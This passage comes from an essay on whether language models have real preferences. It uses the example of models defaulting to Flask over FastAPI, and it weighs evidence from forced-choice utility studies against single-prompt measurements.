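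This argument has a respectable precedent in Samuelson's proposal to define preferences by choices. Evidence from inside the models doesn't refute it. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity when it read a single outcome, and the predictions improved with scale. That shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the model uses this information to choose.

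The best reply accepts that preferences are dispositions, but adds that they are dispositions to choose between things, and that one preference should explain many choices. If someone prefers tea to coffee, we can predict what they will order, what they will accept as a substitute and roughly what they would pay to avoid coffee. The 88% figure lets us predict only what a model writes after one request. Models A, B and C in the invented table all have the disposition in question, but they behave differently when FastAPI is an option. If we say that all three "prefer Flask", we need another word for what is true of A but not of C.

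The evidence that models have preferences varies in strength. A coding agent that mentions one tool and installs another has come closer to comparing options than a model that writes Flask without mentioning FastAPI. Mazeika and colleagues' forced choices are stronger evidence of a preference, because one ranking accounts for thousands of answers. But in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the same kind of ranking didn't affect how well the models worked.

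The objection is right that there is no sharp boundary. Nobody can say how many rewordings, trade-offs and opposing reasons a choice has to withstand before it counts as a preference. But we can still tell clear cases apart, and a default measured with a single prompt is clearly too little evidence of a preference.

A choice that comes from the frequencies in the training data can still be a preference. A programmer may prefer Flask only because she learned from Flask tutorials, and still give up a good deal to keep using it. Something similar could happen in models. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar rankings, and they suspect that overlapping training data are the cause. If so, frequent patterns in text helped produce rankings that pass the tests of transitivity and rewording.

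Post-training can also create a default that has little to do with the original corpus, such as assistants' tendency to answer 7 when asked for a random number, and that default may be only a peak rather than a preference. So even a complete count of the Flask and FastAPI programs in a corpus would not show whether the model prefers one to the other.
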